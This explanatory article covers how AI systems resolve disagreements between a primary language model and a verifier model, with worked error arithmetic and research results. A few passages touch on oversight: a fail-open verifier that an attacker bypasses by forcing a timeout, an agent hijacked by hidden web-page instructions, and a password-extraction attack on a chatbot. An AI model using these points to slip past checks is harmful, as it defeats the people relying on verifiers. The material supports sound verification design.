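# Precedence rules when a language model and its verifier disagree

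## What a precedence rule is

A precedence rule determines what an AI system does when one model produces an answer or action and a second model, assigned to check it, disagrees. Many systems now pair models this way. One model drafts a report, writes code or prepares a payment, and another inspects the result. Eventually the two disagree, and the system delivers one version, a mixture, or nothing. That choice affects how many mistakes and how many good answers reach the user, and programmers often make it without realizing it.

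### Two rules in one product

Microsoft's Researcher contains two such rules. It is an agent inside the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches the web and a customer's own files and writes long reports with citations. In March, Microsoft announced two new modes for it, Critique and Council (gauravanand, 2026, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*).

In Critique, a GPT model from OpenAI plans the research, retrieves sources and writes a draft. A Claude model from Anthropic then reviews the draft and, in the announcement's words, "generates an enhanced report". It checks that the sources are reputable, that the report answers the whole request, and that each key claim has a precise citation before the user receives the report. At launch GPT always drafted and Claude always reviewed, but GeekWire reported that Microsoft expects the models to work in the reverse order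 too. The model that reviews therefore determines the final report, and either company's model could fill that role.

Microsoft has published very little about disagreement between the two models. gauravanand writes that the review should improve the report without turning the reviewer into "a second author". This implies some limit on how far the reviewer may depart from the draft, but gauravanand does not explain what enforces it. None of the steps described in the announcement returns the report to GPT, although the announcement uses the phrase "feedback loop", and Microsoft's support page for Critique describes a single second pass before delivery. Microsoft does not state whether the drafting model can contest an edit, whether the user can open the original draft, or whether the finished report marks what the reviewer changed. It also does not explain what the reviewer does with a claim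 it cannot support (delete it, soften it, search again), or what the user gets if the review stops halfway.

In Council, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model research the same question at the same time, and each writes a complete report. A third model, which Microsoft calls a judge but does not name, then summarises where the reports agree, where they differ in magnitude, framing or interpretation, and what each contributes that the other does not. The user keeps both full reports and, according to Microsoft's support page for Council, can choose one or combine them. Microsoft does document that this mode shows disagreements to the user, but it does not state how the judge decides which differences are meaningful enough to mention. That omission matters a good deal for a reader who opens only the summary.

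In an invented case, a GPT draft puts a market's growth at 12 per cent, citing a vendor's blog, and Claude finds 7 per cent in a government series. Under Critique, the user would probably read 7 per cent, or a cautious sentence with no figure, and might never learn that the models had disagreed. Under Council, one report would give 12 per cent and the other 7, and the summary should point out the difference. The user would know about the dispute and have to settle it.

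Microsoft's pages differ on which of these modes a user gets by default. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, Critique runs by default once an organisation has enabled Anthropic's models. According to the April revision of Microsoft's *MC1265765* (2026), a notice to administrators, Critique runs when the user picks "Critique" from the menu. An earlier version of the notice had "Auto" instead. Administrators can't switch the two modes on or off separately. Both modes belong to Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, and are scheduled for general release in December 2026, according to the roadmap entries *RM558538* (Microsoft, 2026) and *RM553213* (Microsoft, 2026).

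### Primary model, verifier and controller

The primary model produces the answer, draft or action. Researchers also call it the generator, solver, executor or agent. The verifier, also called the judge, reviewer, critic or classifier, checks that output. Its verdict may be a simple approval or rejection, a list of faults, or a score that counts as a rejection below some threshold. The controller is the ordinary program code that runs both models, passes text between them and determines which output the system uses. Engineers often call this code a harness or an orchestrator.

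In Critique, GPT is the primary model and Claude is the verifier, although Claude also rewrites. Council fits the scheme loosely, since it has two primary models and a judge that compares them but doesn't have to approve either.

One reason to use a separate verifier is that agents asked to grade their own work tend to praise it, even when a person would find it plainly mediocre, according to an Anthropic engineer describing a system that builds whole applications over several hours. A separate evaluator also starts out lenient, but the engineer found it far easier to make one sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own output. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, which documents a critic for coding work, adds that a critic is less likely to share the author's blind spots if it is a different model. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork* similarly describes Critique as a way to "separate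 generation from evaluation".

A separate verifier can still approve faulty work. In early runs, the Anthropic evaluator found real faults but judged them unimportant and approved the work. No precedence rule could have helped, because a rule applies only after the verifier rejects the work.

Verifiers also reject good work. Suppose a primary model writes 100 drafts, of which 20 are bad. If the verifier rejects 15 of the 20 bad drafts, its recall (*s*) is 75 per cent. If it also rejects 8 of the 80 good drafts, its false rejection rate (*f*) is 10 per cent. Companies tend to report the first figure as a false-negative rate, here 25 per cent, and to call the second a false-positive rate. The verifier is wrong in 8 of its 23 rejections, about a third, so a rule that always sided with it would also make errors. If the primary model can respond to rejections, uptake matters too. Uptake is how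 often the model changes its output after a justified rejection.

### The possible rules

The least demanding precedence rule is to default to the primary model's output. For example, a translation service might run every text past a checker, log the checker's objections and publish the translations regardless. A company may choose this rule deliberately, to find out how often a new checker is right before giving it any power.

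A slightly stronger rule requires the primary model to reconsider but lets it make the final decision. GitHub's rubber duck is an example. In Copilot CLI, a command-line coding assistant, the main agent can give its plan, code or tests to a critic from a different model family. The critic has read-only access to the code, lists problems by severity and recommends fixes. The main agent then decides what to do with them. GitHub (2026) explained in June that the tool chooses when a second opinion might help, although users can also request one, so the main agent also has a large influence on whether a disagreement arises. The user sees the main agent's summary of the critique in the timeline, not the critic's own words.

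Under a third rule, the verifier edits last, as in Critique. A newspaper follows this rule when a copy editor corrects a story after the reporter has gone home and sends it straight to the printer, so nobody catches the editor's mistakes.

A veto gives the verifier less authority than that, because it can reject an answer but cannot choose what happens instead. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for developers, runs both the user's prompt and the model's reply through classifiers that, according to Microsoft, detect certain kinds of harmful content and act on them. When a classifier blocks a reply, it exercises a veto. The controller must then decide what follows, and may ask for a new attempt or abstain, which means giving no answer. The Anthropic application builder asks for a new attempt. Its evaluator clicks through the running program and grades each chunk of work on several criteria.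 If any grade falls below a hard threshold, the chunk fails and the generator receives a detailed list of what went wrong.

The same system uses another rule before any code is written. The generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, the evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange revisions until they agree on a contract. Either can block the other by withholding agreement. Unlike a veto, this rule lets the evaluator request a specific change and the generator reject it. It also needs a fallback, because the two models could exchange revisions indefinitely. A designer who caps the number of rounds has to specify what happens if the models reach the cap without agreeing.

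The program can instead escalate a disputed case, which means passing it to a third party to decide. For example, a model prepares an invoice payment, the verifier objects that the account number does not match the supplier's earlier invoices, and the program holds the payment until a clerk has looked at it. The third party is usually a person, but it can be a third model, in which case its errors also affect the outcome.

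Finally, the system can show both versions without choosing between them, as Council does. Council's user resembles the clerk, except that the clerk has to rule before any money moves, while the user already has both reports and may forward the first without comparing them.

Real systems mix these rules. A controller might apply a veto for two rounds and then escalate, or it might let the verifier block output with security faults but treat its remarks on style as suggestions.

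### Advisory and binding verdicts

A verdict is advisory if the primary model or a person may disregard it, and binding if the surrounding program enforces it, so that the primary model cannot proceed past a rejection. If a primary model could ignore every objection and still have its output reach the user, the verdict is advisory.

| Rule | What goes out after a rejection | Force of the verdict |
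|---|---|---|
| Primary prevails | The primary model's output, unchanged | Advisory |
| Primary reconsiders, then decides | The primary model's output, revised or not | Advisory |
| Verifier edits last | The verifier's version | Binding, since the primary model has no further turn |
| Verifier vetoes | Nothing, until a new attempt passes | Binding |
| Both must agree | Nothing, until both accept one version | Binding, and the primary model can also refuse |
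| Third party decides | Whatever the third party allows | Binding on the primary model, advisory to the third party |
| System shows both | Both versions | Advisory to the reader |

A finding's label can misleadingly suggest that the critic has authority over the main agent. The rubber duck critic lists its most serious findings as "blocking issues", which GitHub defines as faults that must be fixed for the work to succeed. The term describes how severe the fault is, but the critic can't block anything because the main agent still decides. Instructing the main agent in its prompt to fix all blocking issues might well lead it to fix more of them, but the verdict would remain advisory as long as compliance depended on that agent.

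### When no verdict arrives

Verifiers sometimes time out, crash or return text that the controller cannot interpret. A system that fails open treats the missing verdict as an approval, while one that fails closed treats it as a rejection.

Long before language models, computer security favoured systems that stay secure when they fail. NIST's *fail secure*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the term as a way of terminating that prevents the loss of a secure state when a failure occurs. STIG Viewer (2023), which reproduces US defence requirements for software, states that a failure should follow the same path through the code as a refusal, so a function that checks a user's permission should deny it if an error occurs.

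The choice is less obvious for a verifier, because failing closed has drawbacks. If a writing assistant delivers no text whenever its style checker is down, its users lose more than they gain. With a payment, failing closed does more good than harm. Failing open would also let anyone who can make the verifier time out, perhaps by sending it an enormous document, bypass it.

Verdicts that the controller can't parse cause failures that are harder to notice. Suppose a controller searches the verifier's reply for the word "REJECT" and treats everything else as approval. It would then count "this should not go out in its present form" as a pass. The system has failed open for that reply, even though the rule makes the verifier's veto binding.

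The two distinctions are independent. A system can fail closed and still have an advisory verdict if its controller requires a review before work continues, and halts if none arrives, but lets the primary model ignore the review's contents.

### Systems with no written rule

Many designs specify only that a second model reviews the output. They still have a precedence rule, which is whatever the code does after a rejection.

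In a simple loop, the controller requests a draft from the primary model and sends it to the verifier. If the verifier rejects the draft, the controller returns the objections and requests a rewrite. To prevent an endless exchange, the programmer allows three rounds and has the function return the latest draft when the loop ends. Most test runs end in approval, so the verifier appears to have a veto. But if the verifier rejects the third draft too, the function still returns it, and the user can't tell it from an approved draft. The programmer meant only to limit the number of rounds, but the code defaults to the primary in the hardest cases. The verifier would have had a veto if the function had raised an error after the third rejection.

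Other small choices have similar effects. If the controller saves the verdict in a field that no later code reads, the primary model's output always stands. If the controller forwards whatever text came last, the customer receives the verifier's text, even if it is a list of objections instead of a corrected report.

To find the rule in such a system, one can follow a rejected output through the code until it reaches the user or stops. Microsoft's customers cannot do this for Critique. They know the order in which the two models run, but Microsoft has not published what the controller does when the reviewer rejects a draft as beyond repair.

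## How each rule changes the number of errors

The number of errors a rule lets through depends largely on the share of the primary model's outputs that are good (*a*), the verifier's recall (*s*) and its false rejection rate (*f*). Suppose the primary model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are good (*a* = 0.9), and the verifier has *s* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.1. The verifier then rejects 70 of the 100 bad outputs and 90 of the 900 good ones, or 160 in total.

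If the primary prevails, users receive all 1,000 outputs, including the 100 bad ones. The share of bad outputs is 1 − *a*, which doesn't depend on *s* or *f*, so even a perfect verifier would not reduce the number of errors.

Under a veto, bad outputs that still reach users make up (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*) of the total, here 30 in 1,000. The veto also withholds 90 good outputs, which is *a* × *f* of the total. Users receive 840 outputs, of which 3.6 per cent are bad.

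| Rule | Errors released | Good outputs withheld | Cost, if an error costs 5 and a withheld good output costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary prevails | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Verifier vetoes | 30 | 90 | 240 |
| System reverses every rejected yes/no answer | 120 | 0 | 600 |
| Third party decides, and never errs | 30 | 0 | 150, plus 160 reviews |

### When a veto is worth its cost

A veto is worth having when the errors it stops would cost more than the good outputs it withholds:

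(1 − *a*) × *s* × cost of a released error > *a* × *f* × cost of a withheld good output

In the example, the veto stops 70 errors and withholds 90 good outputs, so it is better than the default only if a released error does more than 90/70, or about 1.3, times as much harm as a withheld good output. If a released error does five times as much harm, the total harm is 500 under the default and 240 under the veto, counting each withheld good output as 1.

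That calculation assumes that withholding a bad output does no harm, but it often does, because the user asked for something and got nothing. If every blank counts as one unit of harm, the veto's total is 310 units and the break-even rises to about 2.3. A translation service whose mistakes are merely awkward might fall below that, though a payment system probably wouldn't.

Escalation sends all 160 rejected cases to a third party. A reviewer who never errs would release the 90 good outputs and block the 70 bad ones, leaving only the 30 errors that the verifier missed. With such a reviewer, escalation is better than the plain veto if 160 reviews cost less than the loss from withholding 90 good outputs, which means each review must cost less than about 0.56 times the loss from one withheld output. A reviewer who misjudges a tenth of both the good and the bad outputs would release 7 more errors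 and block 9 good outputs.

A strict verifier can make escalation expensive. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies cascades, in which a cheap model answers every question and a stronger model checks the answers and replaces those it rejects. On hard competition mathematics, GPT-4.1 missed only about 5 per cent of the cheap model's errors. But it rejected 46 per cent of the answers when only 39 per cent were wrong, so at least 7 of every 46 rejected answers were correct. The stronger model had to answer nearly half the questions, which defeats the purpose of a cascade.

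### Replacing a rejected answer

Deferring to the verifier works less well when the system replaces a rejected output instead of withholding it. With yes/no answers, the replacement is the opposite answer, which corrects a wrong answer but spoils a right one. Reversing all 160 rejected answers corrects 70 and spoils 90. Accuracy falls from 90 to 88 per cent, even though the verifier rejects most of the wrong answers and only a tenth of the right ones.

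Reversal raises accuracy when (1 − *a*) × *s* exceeds *a* × *f*. Rearranged, the condition is:

*s* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the primary model is correct. It equals one at 50 per cent accuracy, nine at 90 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. The verifier in the example has a ratio of seven, so it does not meet the condition. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) derives the same condition for models that revise an answer after another agent disagrees, and tests it on five models.

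When there are more than two possible answers, finding an error doesn't supply the correction. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) adds two rates to the accounting. One is the chance that a justified rejection leads to a correct replacement (*r*), and the other is the chance that a mistaken rejection turns a good answer into a bad one (*b*). The share of bad answers after correction is then:

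(1 − *a*)(1 − *s* × *r*) + *a* × *f* × *b*

If replacement repairs 80 per cent of the bad answers it touches and breaks 10 per cent of the good ones, the example ends with 44 + 9 = 53 errors, compared with 100 under the default. If it repairs only 10 per cent of the bad answers, the total is 102, which is worse than ignoring the verifier. A repair rate that low is realistic when the primary model never learned the fact in question. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* puts a model's chance of repairing such an error near zero unless the system supplies the correct value, however many errors the verifier finds.

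The same formula applies whether the verifier makes the final edit or the primary model reconsiders its answer, although in the second case *r* also depends on how often the primary model accepts the verifier's feedback. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) also counts corrected errors and corrupted answers separately, and notes that Liu and Meng arrived at the same two rates independently.

### When to defer to the primary model

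Deferring to a strong primary model is right when the aim is accuracy, a wrong answer does no more harm than the loss of a right one, and the only alternative is to overrule the model. Even a very good verifier can add more errors than it removes. Suppose the primary model is right 99 per cent of the time, and the verifier has a recall of 0.9 and a false rejection rate of 0.02. The ratio of recall to false rejection rate is 45, but it would have to exceed 99 for overruling to reduce errors. Over 1,000 yes/no answers, overruling the model whenever the verifier rejects its answer would correct 9 answers and spoil about 20.

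Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, observed this with disaster-response plans, which require a model to choose software tools and connect them correctly. The model generated many plans for each task, and the system picked the most common one, which was right on roughly 70 per cent of tasks. When the researchers let a verifier with access to the tools' specifications overrule the vote, it corrected 90 wrong choices but overturned 175 right ones.

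Verifiers also tend to reject correct solutions to problems they can't solve themselves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers, and found that the verifiers accepted fewer correct solutions as the problems got harder. A verifier often worked out its own answer, got it wrong, and then rejected the correct answer because it didn't match. On the hard problems, 39.1 per cent of the false rejections contained a mistake of this kind. A primary model much stronger than its verifier would regularly have correct answers rejected this way.

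Simpler checkers also reject correct answers, but for more superficial reasons. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, cites an audit of 226,000 responses that answer checkers had rejected. The audit found that 38.5 per cent were correct, and that these were usually rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

The case for deferring to the model weakens quickly when errors do serious harm. A veto is justified if *s*/*f* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*) divided by how many times worse it is to release an error than to block a right answer. If releasing an error is five times worse, the threshold in the example falls from nine to 1.8, and the verifier passes easily with its ratio of seven. If it is a hundred times worse, almost any verifier that rejects bad outputs more often than good ones deserves a veto. This supports blocking an answer but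 not reversing it, because reversing a right answer releases an error.

Deference also depends on an estimate of *a*, which may be wrong for the disputed cases. In the example, reversal reduces errors once the primary model's accuracy drops below 87.5 per cent. At 80 per cent, it would correct 140 answers, spoil 80 and raise accuracy to 86 per cent. If the estimate of 90 per cent is three percentage points too high, deference is therefore the wrong choice, and a model's accuracy can easily vary by more than that between a test set and real customers. If hidden instructions on a web page have hijacked an agent, its usual 90 per cent accuracy is irrelevant to the action it now proposes, and deference leaves the decision with the compromised model.

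An operator also cannot safely estimate *a* from the verifier's approvals. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small model on corrections to the answers rejected by a verifier that was cheap to run. The error rate of the delivered answers, as measured by the verifier, stayed near 3 per cent throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14 to 32 per cent. This was a single training run, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance. It arises because every error the verifier accepts is counted as a success.

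### Asking for another attempt

In many systems, the controller can respond to a rejection by requesting a new draft, instead of giving the disputed answer or none. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, give this as a reason to treat the two kinds of verifier error differently. If a verifier accepts a faulty step of reasoning, later steps may build on it, whereas a mistaken rejection often requires only another try.

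Retrying sets the verifier a much easier test. Suppose the controller keeps requesting drafts until one passes. The share of delivered answers that are good is then the verifier's precision, meaning the share of accepted outputs that are good:

*a*(1 − *f*) / [*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)]

This exceeds *a*, and so improves on the default, whenever *s* is larger than *f*. The ratio of *s* to *f* no longer has to reach nine. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that if the verifier's errors are independent of the primary model's, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *s*). In the example that factor is three, so odds of 9 to 1 become 27 to 1, or 96.4 per cent. The primary model writes about 1.2 drafts for each one delivered.

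In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define "verifier gain" as the verifier's precision minus the primary model's accuracy, which is 6.4 percentage points here. They tested 144 pairings of models, letting each primary model retry up to ten times and keeping the last attempt if none passed. The predicted gain tracked the actual improvement more closely at ten attempts than at three.

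When attempts are limited, some tasks end without an answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for the chance of delivering a good answer, counting a blank as a failure. In the example, this chance is 81 per cent with one attempt, 94 per cent with two and 96 per cent with three, compared with 90 per cent for the default. Using this verifier with a single retry is therefore more accurate than the default, although reversing the answers the verifier rejects would lower accuracy.

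Those figures assume that every task is equally difficult. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves a mathematics problem 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution 96 per cent of the time. The figure calculated from the model's measured success rate on each problem is 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. On such problems, further attempts mostly produce more wrong answers that the verifier might accept.

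False rejections cluster as well. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines programs that language models write to check the work of agents. Some of these programs rejected every test case for their task, good or bad, and caused 88 to 96 per cent of all false rejections. No good draft can pass such a program, however many attempts the controller allows.

### Errors that the verifier shares

Recall depends on both the verifier and the primary model, so an operator has to measure *s* on the errors of the primary model it uses. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, while strong models tend to make an early mistake and reason consistently from it, so the finished solution looks sound.

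If recall were 0.17 in the 1,000-output example and the false rejection rate stayed the same, the veto would stop 17 errors and still withhold 90 good outputs. Counting each missed error as five withheld good outputs, the weighted total would be 505 with the veto and 500 without it. An operator who upgraded the primary model but kept the old estimate of *s* would not notice that the veto had become slightly worse than no veto.

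Rajput and colleagues found the same trend with a fixed verifier, GPT-4o-mini, on school mathematics. The verifier missed 12 per cent of the errors made by a model with half a billion parameters and 55 per cent of those made by a model with 14 billion. The increase levelled off among the larger models.

Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that verifiers helped most when they came from a different family than the primary model, and least when a model checked its own answers. A verifier was more likely to accept another model's mistakes when the two models' solutions were more alike. This supports pairing models from different companies, as Microsoft does in Critique, although such models can still make the same mistakes.

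Testing the verifier on planted errors, or on another model's errors, can badly overstate its recall. The operator can get a better estimate by labeling the primary model's real outputs, by hand or with a reliable test, and calculating what fraction of the bad ones the verifier rejects. The operator would need to repeat this whenever either model changes.

### Adding more checkers

If an output must pass a second checker with the same rates as the first, and their verdicts are independent, released errors fall from 30 to 9, but withheld good outputs rise from 90 to 171. Counting each released error as five withheld good outputs, the weighted total falls from 240 to 216. A third checker raises it to about 257, because few errors remain for it to stop and it withholds more good outputs.

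Real checkers are seldom independent. In the worst case, the second checker misses the same 30 errors as the first and adds its own false rejections, bringing the total to 321. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models the cases in between. In its model, half of the initial answers are wrong, each check catches 70 per cent of errors on average and never rejects good work, and any two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 0.24 per cent of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With the correlation, 4.7 per cent are wrong, about 20 times as many. The errors that reach the fifth check have already passed four similar checks, so they are unusually hard for it to catch.

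Every checker of a given kind may miss some of the same errors. If 10 of the 100 bad outputs contain such errors, those 10 will go out however many checkers of that kind the company installs. Han concludes that it's better to change the model family, the source of evidence or the type of check than to add another similar model.

Voting lets a system use several checkers without giving each one a veto. In Watts and Sokol's *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, *n* checkers judge each draft, and the controller requests a new one unless at least *k* of them approve. If each checker approves a good draft with probability *p*, the chance that the draft goes out is the binomial probability of at least *k* approvals in *n*. Bad drafts follow the same formula with a lower *p*, and voting widens the difference between good and bad drafts'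 chances of going out.

Watts and Sokol tried six checkers on two tasks. In the first, a simulated user pressed GPT-4o-mini to accept a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and the model gave a wrong answer 62 per cent of the time. With voting and regeneration, 15.6 per cent of the delivered answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In the second, an attacker tried to extract a password from a customer service bot. The bot revealed it in 11 of 50 preliminary trials (22 per cent) and, after checking, in 3.2 per cent of delivered replies. Comparing these two rates somewhat overstates the improvement, because only about 15 per cent of the drafts in the main run leaked the password.

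The formula predicted 15.5 and 2.2 per cent, but those predictions match a threshold of three approvals out of six, rather than the four that Watts and Sokol give. With four, the formula predicts 3.7 per cent for the mathematics task. Anyone choosing a threshold from these results should recalculate it.

More voters help only if at least one good draft is more likely to be approved than every bad draft. Otherwise, as *n* and *k* rise, the drafts that survive are increasingly the bad ones that checkers are most likely to approve. Even when the condition holds, such drafts increase the resources needed to reduce failures. If all bad drafts on the mathematics task were equally easy to catch, each tenfold cut in the failure rate would require an additional 3.8 times the resources used for an unchecked answer. Once Watts and Sokol allowed for differences between drafts, this figure rose to 9.9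 times.

Different models on a panel still tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. 100 people had labelled each pair. By the standard formula, a panel of *n* judges is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*) independent votes, where *c* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time.

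The figures for other panels are similar. Ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), and 21 configurations were worth about 2.6 in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping. The two studies that compared panels with their best member got different results. In Kohli's tests, the best judge matched or beat the panel, while in *SynthAVE* the panel beat every judge in it. *SynthAVE* also found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family contributes more than adding a new prompt.

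Majority voting can lower precision. Suppose one judge accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, while a majority of several judges accepts 90 and 50 per cent. If half the candidates are right, precision falls from 67 to 64 per cent, because voting raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Iyengar proves that, when the system can keep drawing new candidates, voting lowers precision if and only if this happens. It happened with real judges on a set of competition mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers were approved by at least six of eight judges, but not on a set of graduate science questions.

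A third model that settles disputes may share the blind spot. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models whether a fixed procedure could check particular rules. When all four agreed that it could, they were right 97 to 99 per cent of the time on material where their errors differed, but only 83 per cent of the time on a deployed agent's own rules, where they tended to make the same mistake. The percentages are approximate because models assigned the reference labels for the real rules. Rhodes first tried to filter out the mistakes by comparing the results with a reference judge's, but agreement with the judge didn't show which rules were checkable.

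### Tied scores

Some verifiers score several candidates instead of accepting or rejecting one. The controller returns the candidate with the highest score, so it needs a rule for ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge would pick the first. If the judge gives all four the same score and the controller picks at random, the expected quality is about 0.74, the same as picking at random without a judge.

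Ties like this are common. When Landesberg had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values and gave tied scores to 67 per cent of pairs. Picking the highest-scoring of four answers achieved only 21 per cent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. The scores still correlated moderately with the reference ratings across the dataset, but mostly because both were lower for some prompts than for others, which doesn't help identify the best answer to a given prompt.

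Asking the judge to compare two answers directly worked better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60 to 4 per cent, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21 to 61 per cent. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier. The gains were also less consistent when the judge chose among four answers.

A tie-breaking rule can also act as a precedence rule. Suppose a controller scores the primary model's draft and the verifier's revision, and uses the revision only if its score is higher. The controller then uses the draft whenever the scores tie, but it would use the revision if the rule were "at least as high" instead. If two thirds of pairs tied, the tie-breaking rule would decide most cases.

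## A mathematics experiment in which correct criticism was ignored

If the primary model decides the final answer, a justified objection removes an error only when the model changes its answer and the new answer is right. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured these two steps separately in *Precise but Uncoupled*. In their main experiment, 86 per cent of a reviewer's objections were justified, but the model under review kept its answer after about two thirds of the justified ones.

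The experiment used 4,181 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems up to olympiad level, with ten tiers of difficulty. A single model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, played every role and also served as the evaluator, comparing each submitted answer with the reference answer.

### The four protocols

Yang and colleagues compared four ways of running the model. In the first, the model answers once. In the second, a single agent can submit up to three answers. After a failure, the evaluator gives it a hint that doesn't reveal the answer, and the program reminds it of its earlier attempts. The other two, a pipeline and a group, also allow three submissions with hints, but several copies of the model work on each answer before it goes to the evaluator.

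The pipeline has a planner, an executor and a reviewer, and runs as follows:

1. The planner reads the problem and writes a plan without a final answer.
2. The executor reads the problem and the plan, and produces a candidate answer.
3. The reviewer reads the problem, the plan and the candidate. It writes a diagnosis and an instruction for fixing the fault, then either agrees or sends the work back to the planner or the executor.
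4. If the reviewer agrees, the candidate goes to the evaluator. Otherwise the controller puts the criticism in a separate "advice" field of the next prompt, and the pipeline runs a second round.

The executor can read the advice, acknowledge the warning and return the same answer. One problem asked for the largest starting value that keeps a sequence bounded, and the executor answered 1. The reviewer pointed out a flaw in the argument, but the executor answered 1 again. The reviewer then explained that slightly larger values also work and proposed a specific larger value. Each attempt has only two rounds, so the pipeline submitted 1, and the evaluator marked it wrong. The loop described earlier has the same fault, because it returns its latest draft after three rejections.

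The reviewer was right that the answer was wrong, but following its instruction exactly would not have solved the problem. The value it proposed, √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹), is slightly less than the correct value, 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰.

Before each turn of the discussion, the group's three peers state how confident they are, and the program picks one to speak. Once there is a candidate answer, every peer must approve it, reject it or propose a revision. If a revision replaces the candidate, the peers vote again. The program submits an answer only when all three approve. On a problem whose answer was a set of even numbers, one peer noticed that the set should end at 1,022, not 1,024. The program replaced the candidate, the peers approved the new version, and the evaluator passed it.

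In the pipeline, then, the primary model reconsiders and decides, whereas the group requires agreement.

### Accuracy and uptake

| | One answer | Single agent with retries | Pipeline | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on first submission | 56.8% | 57.4% | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| Correct within the submissions allowed | 56.8% | 78.8% | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Average tokens per problem | 18,385 | 48,123 | 400,351 | 616,499 |
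| Average evaluator calls per problem | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.19 | 1.35 |

The group was the most accurate, 4 percentage points ahead of the pipeline. It led by 5.8 points in the first row, which is the better guide to how these protocols would do in practice, because the retries depend on an evaluator that knows the right answer and few deployed systems have one.

Working together added at most about 2 points to the single agent's result with retries on the two easiest tiers, and about 10 to 20 points on tiers six to nine.

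The pipeline's reviewer, however, was clearly more precise than the peers in the group. Yang and colleagues define a reviewer's precision as the share of its objections that concern wrong answers, whereas in the earlier formula for retries, precision meant the share of accepted answers that are good.

| | Pipeline | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that were justified (precision) | 0.861 | 0.644 |
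| Wrong answers that drew an objection (recall) | 0.754 | 0.872 |
| Next candidate changed after a justified objection (uptake) | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| New candidate correct, if it changed | 15.1% | 30.6% |
| Justified objections that led to a correct answer (repair rate) | 0.051 | 0.286 |

The published counts also imply that the pipeline rejected about 22 per cent of the correct answers it checked, while the peers in the group rejected about 51 per cent. The group still repaired far more errors than the pipeline, because its criticism nearly always changed the candidate answer.

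The repair rate is the product of the two rows above it. For the pipeline, this is 0.336 × 0.151 = 0.051. If the pipeline had matched the group's uptake but corrected answers no better than it did, its repair rate would have been 0.141. Ignored criticism therefore accounts for a factor of about 2.8 in the difference between the protocols, and worse corrections account for a factor of about two.

Poor corrections are common elsewhere. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) likewise separates flagging an error from correcting it. Tanveer (2026) reports in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* that the earlier-named paper found 53 to 94 per cent of revisions following a flagged error to be wrong, depending on the model and the test. In this experiment, the figures were 85 per cent for the pipeline and 69 per cent for the group.

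Yang and colleagues measured uptake by comparing the final answers before and after the criticism, so a changed explanation with the same answer counted as no uptake. Two stricter methods of comparing answers gave almost identical rates. Uptake stayed between 32 and 37 per cent on tiers six to nine, so the pipeline's failure to act on criticism was not limited to the hardest problems.

Part of the difference follows from the rules. In the group, a peer's revision can become the new candidate without the original author's consent, and this counts as uptake. The 93.5 per cent figure shows how much the uptake of criticism can depend on the precedence rule, even when the same model plays every part, but it isn't evidence that the model is more open to persuasion in a group.

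### How much of the accuracy gap uptake explains

The pipeline probably lost to the group only partly because it ignored its reviewer. Within an attempt, review raised the share of correct answers by 5.8 points in the pipeline and 6.7 in the group. That difference of 0.9 points is much smaller than the group's lead on first submissions.

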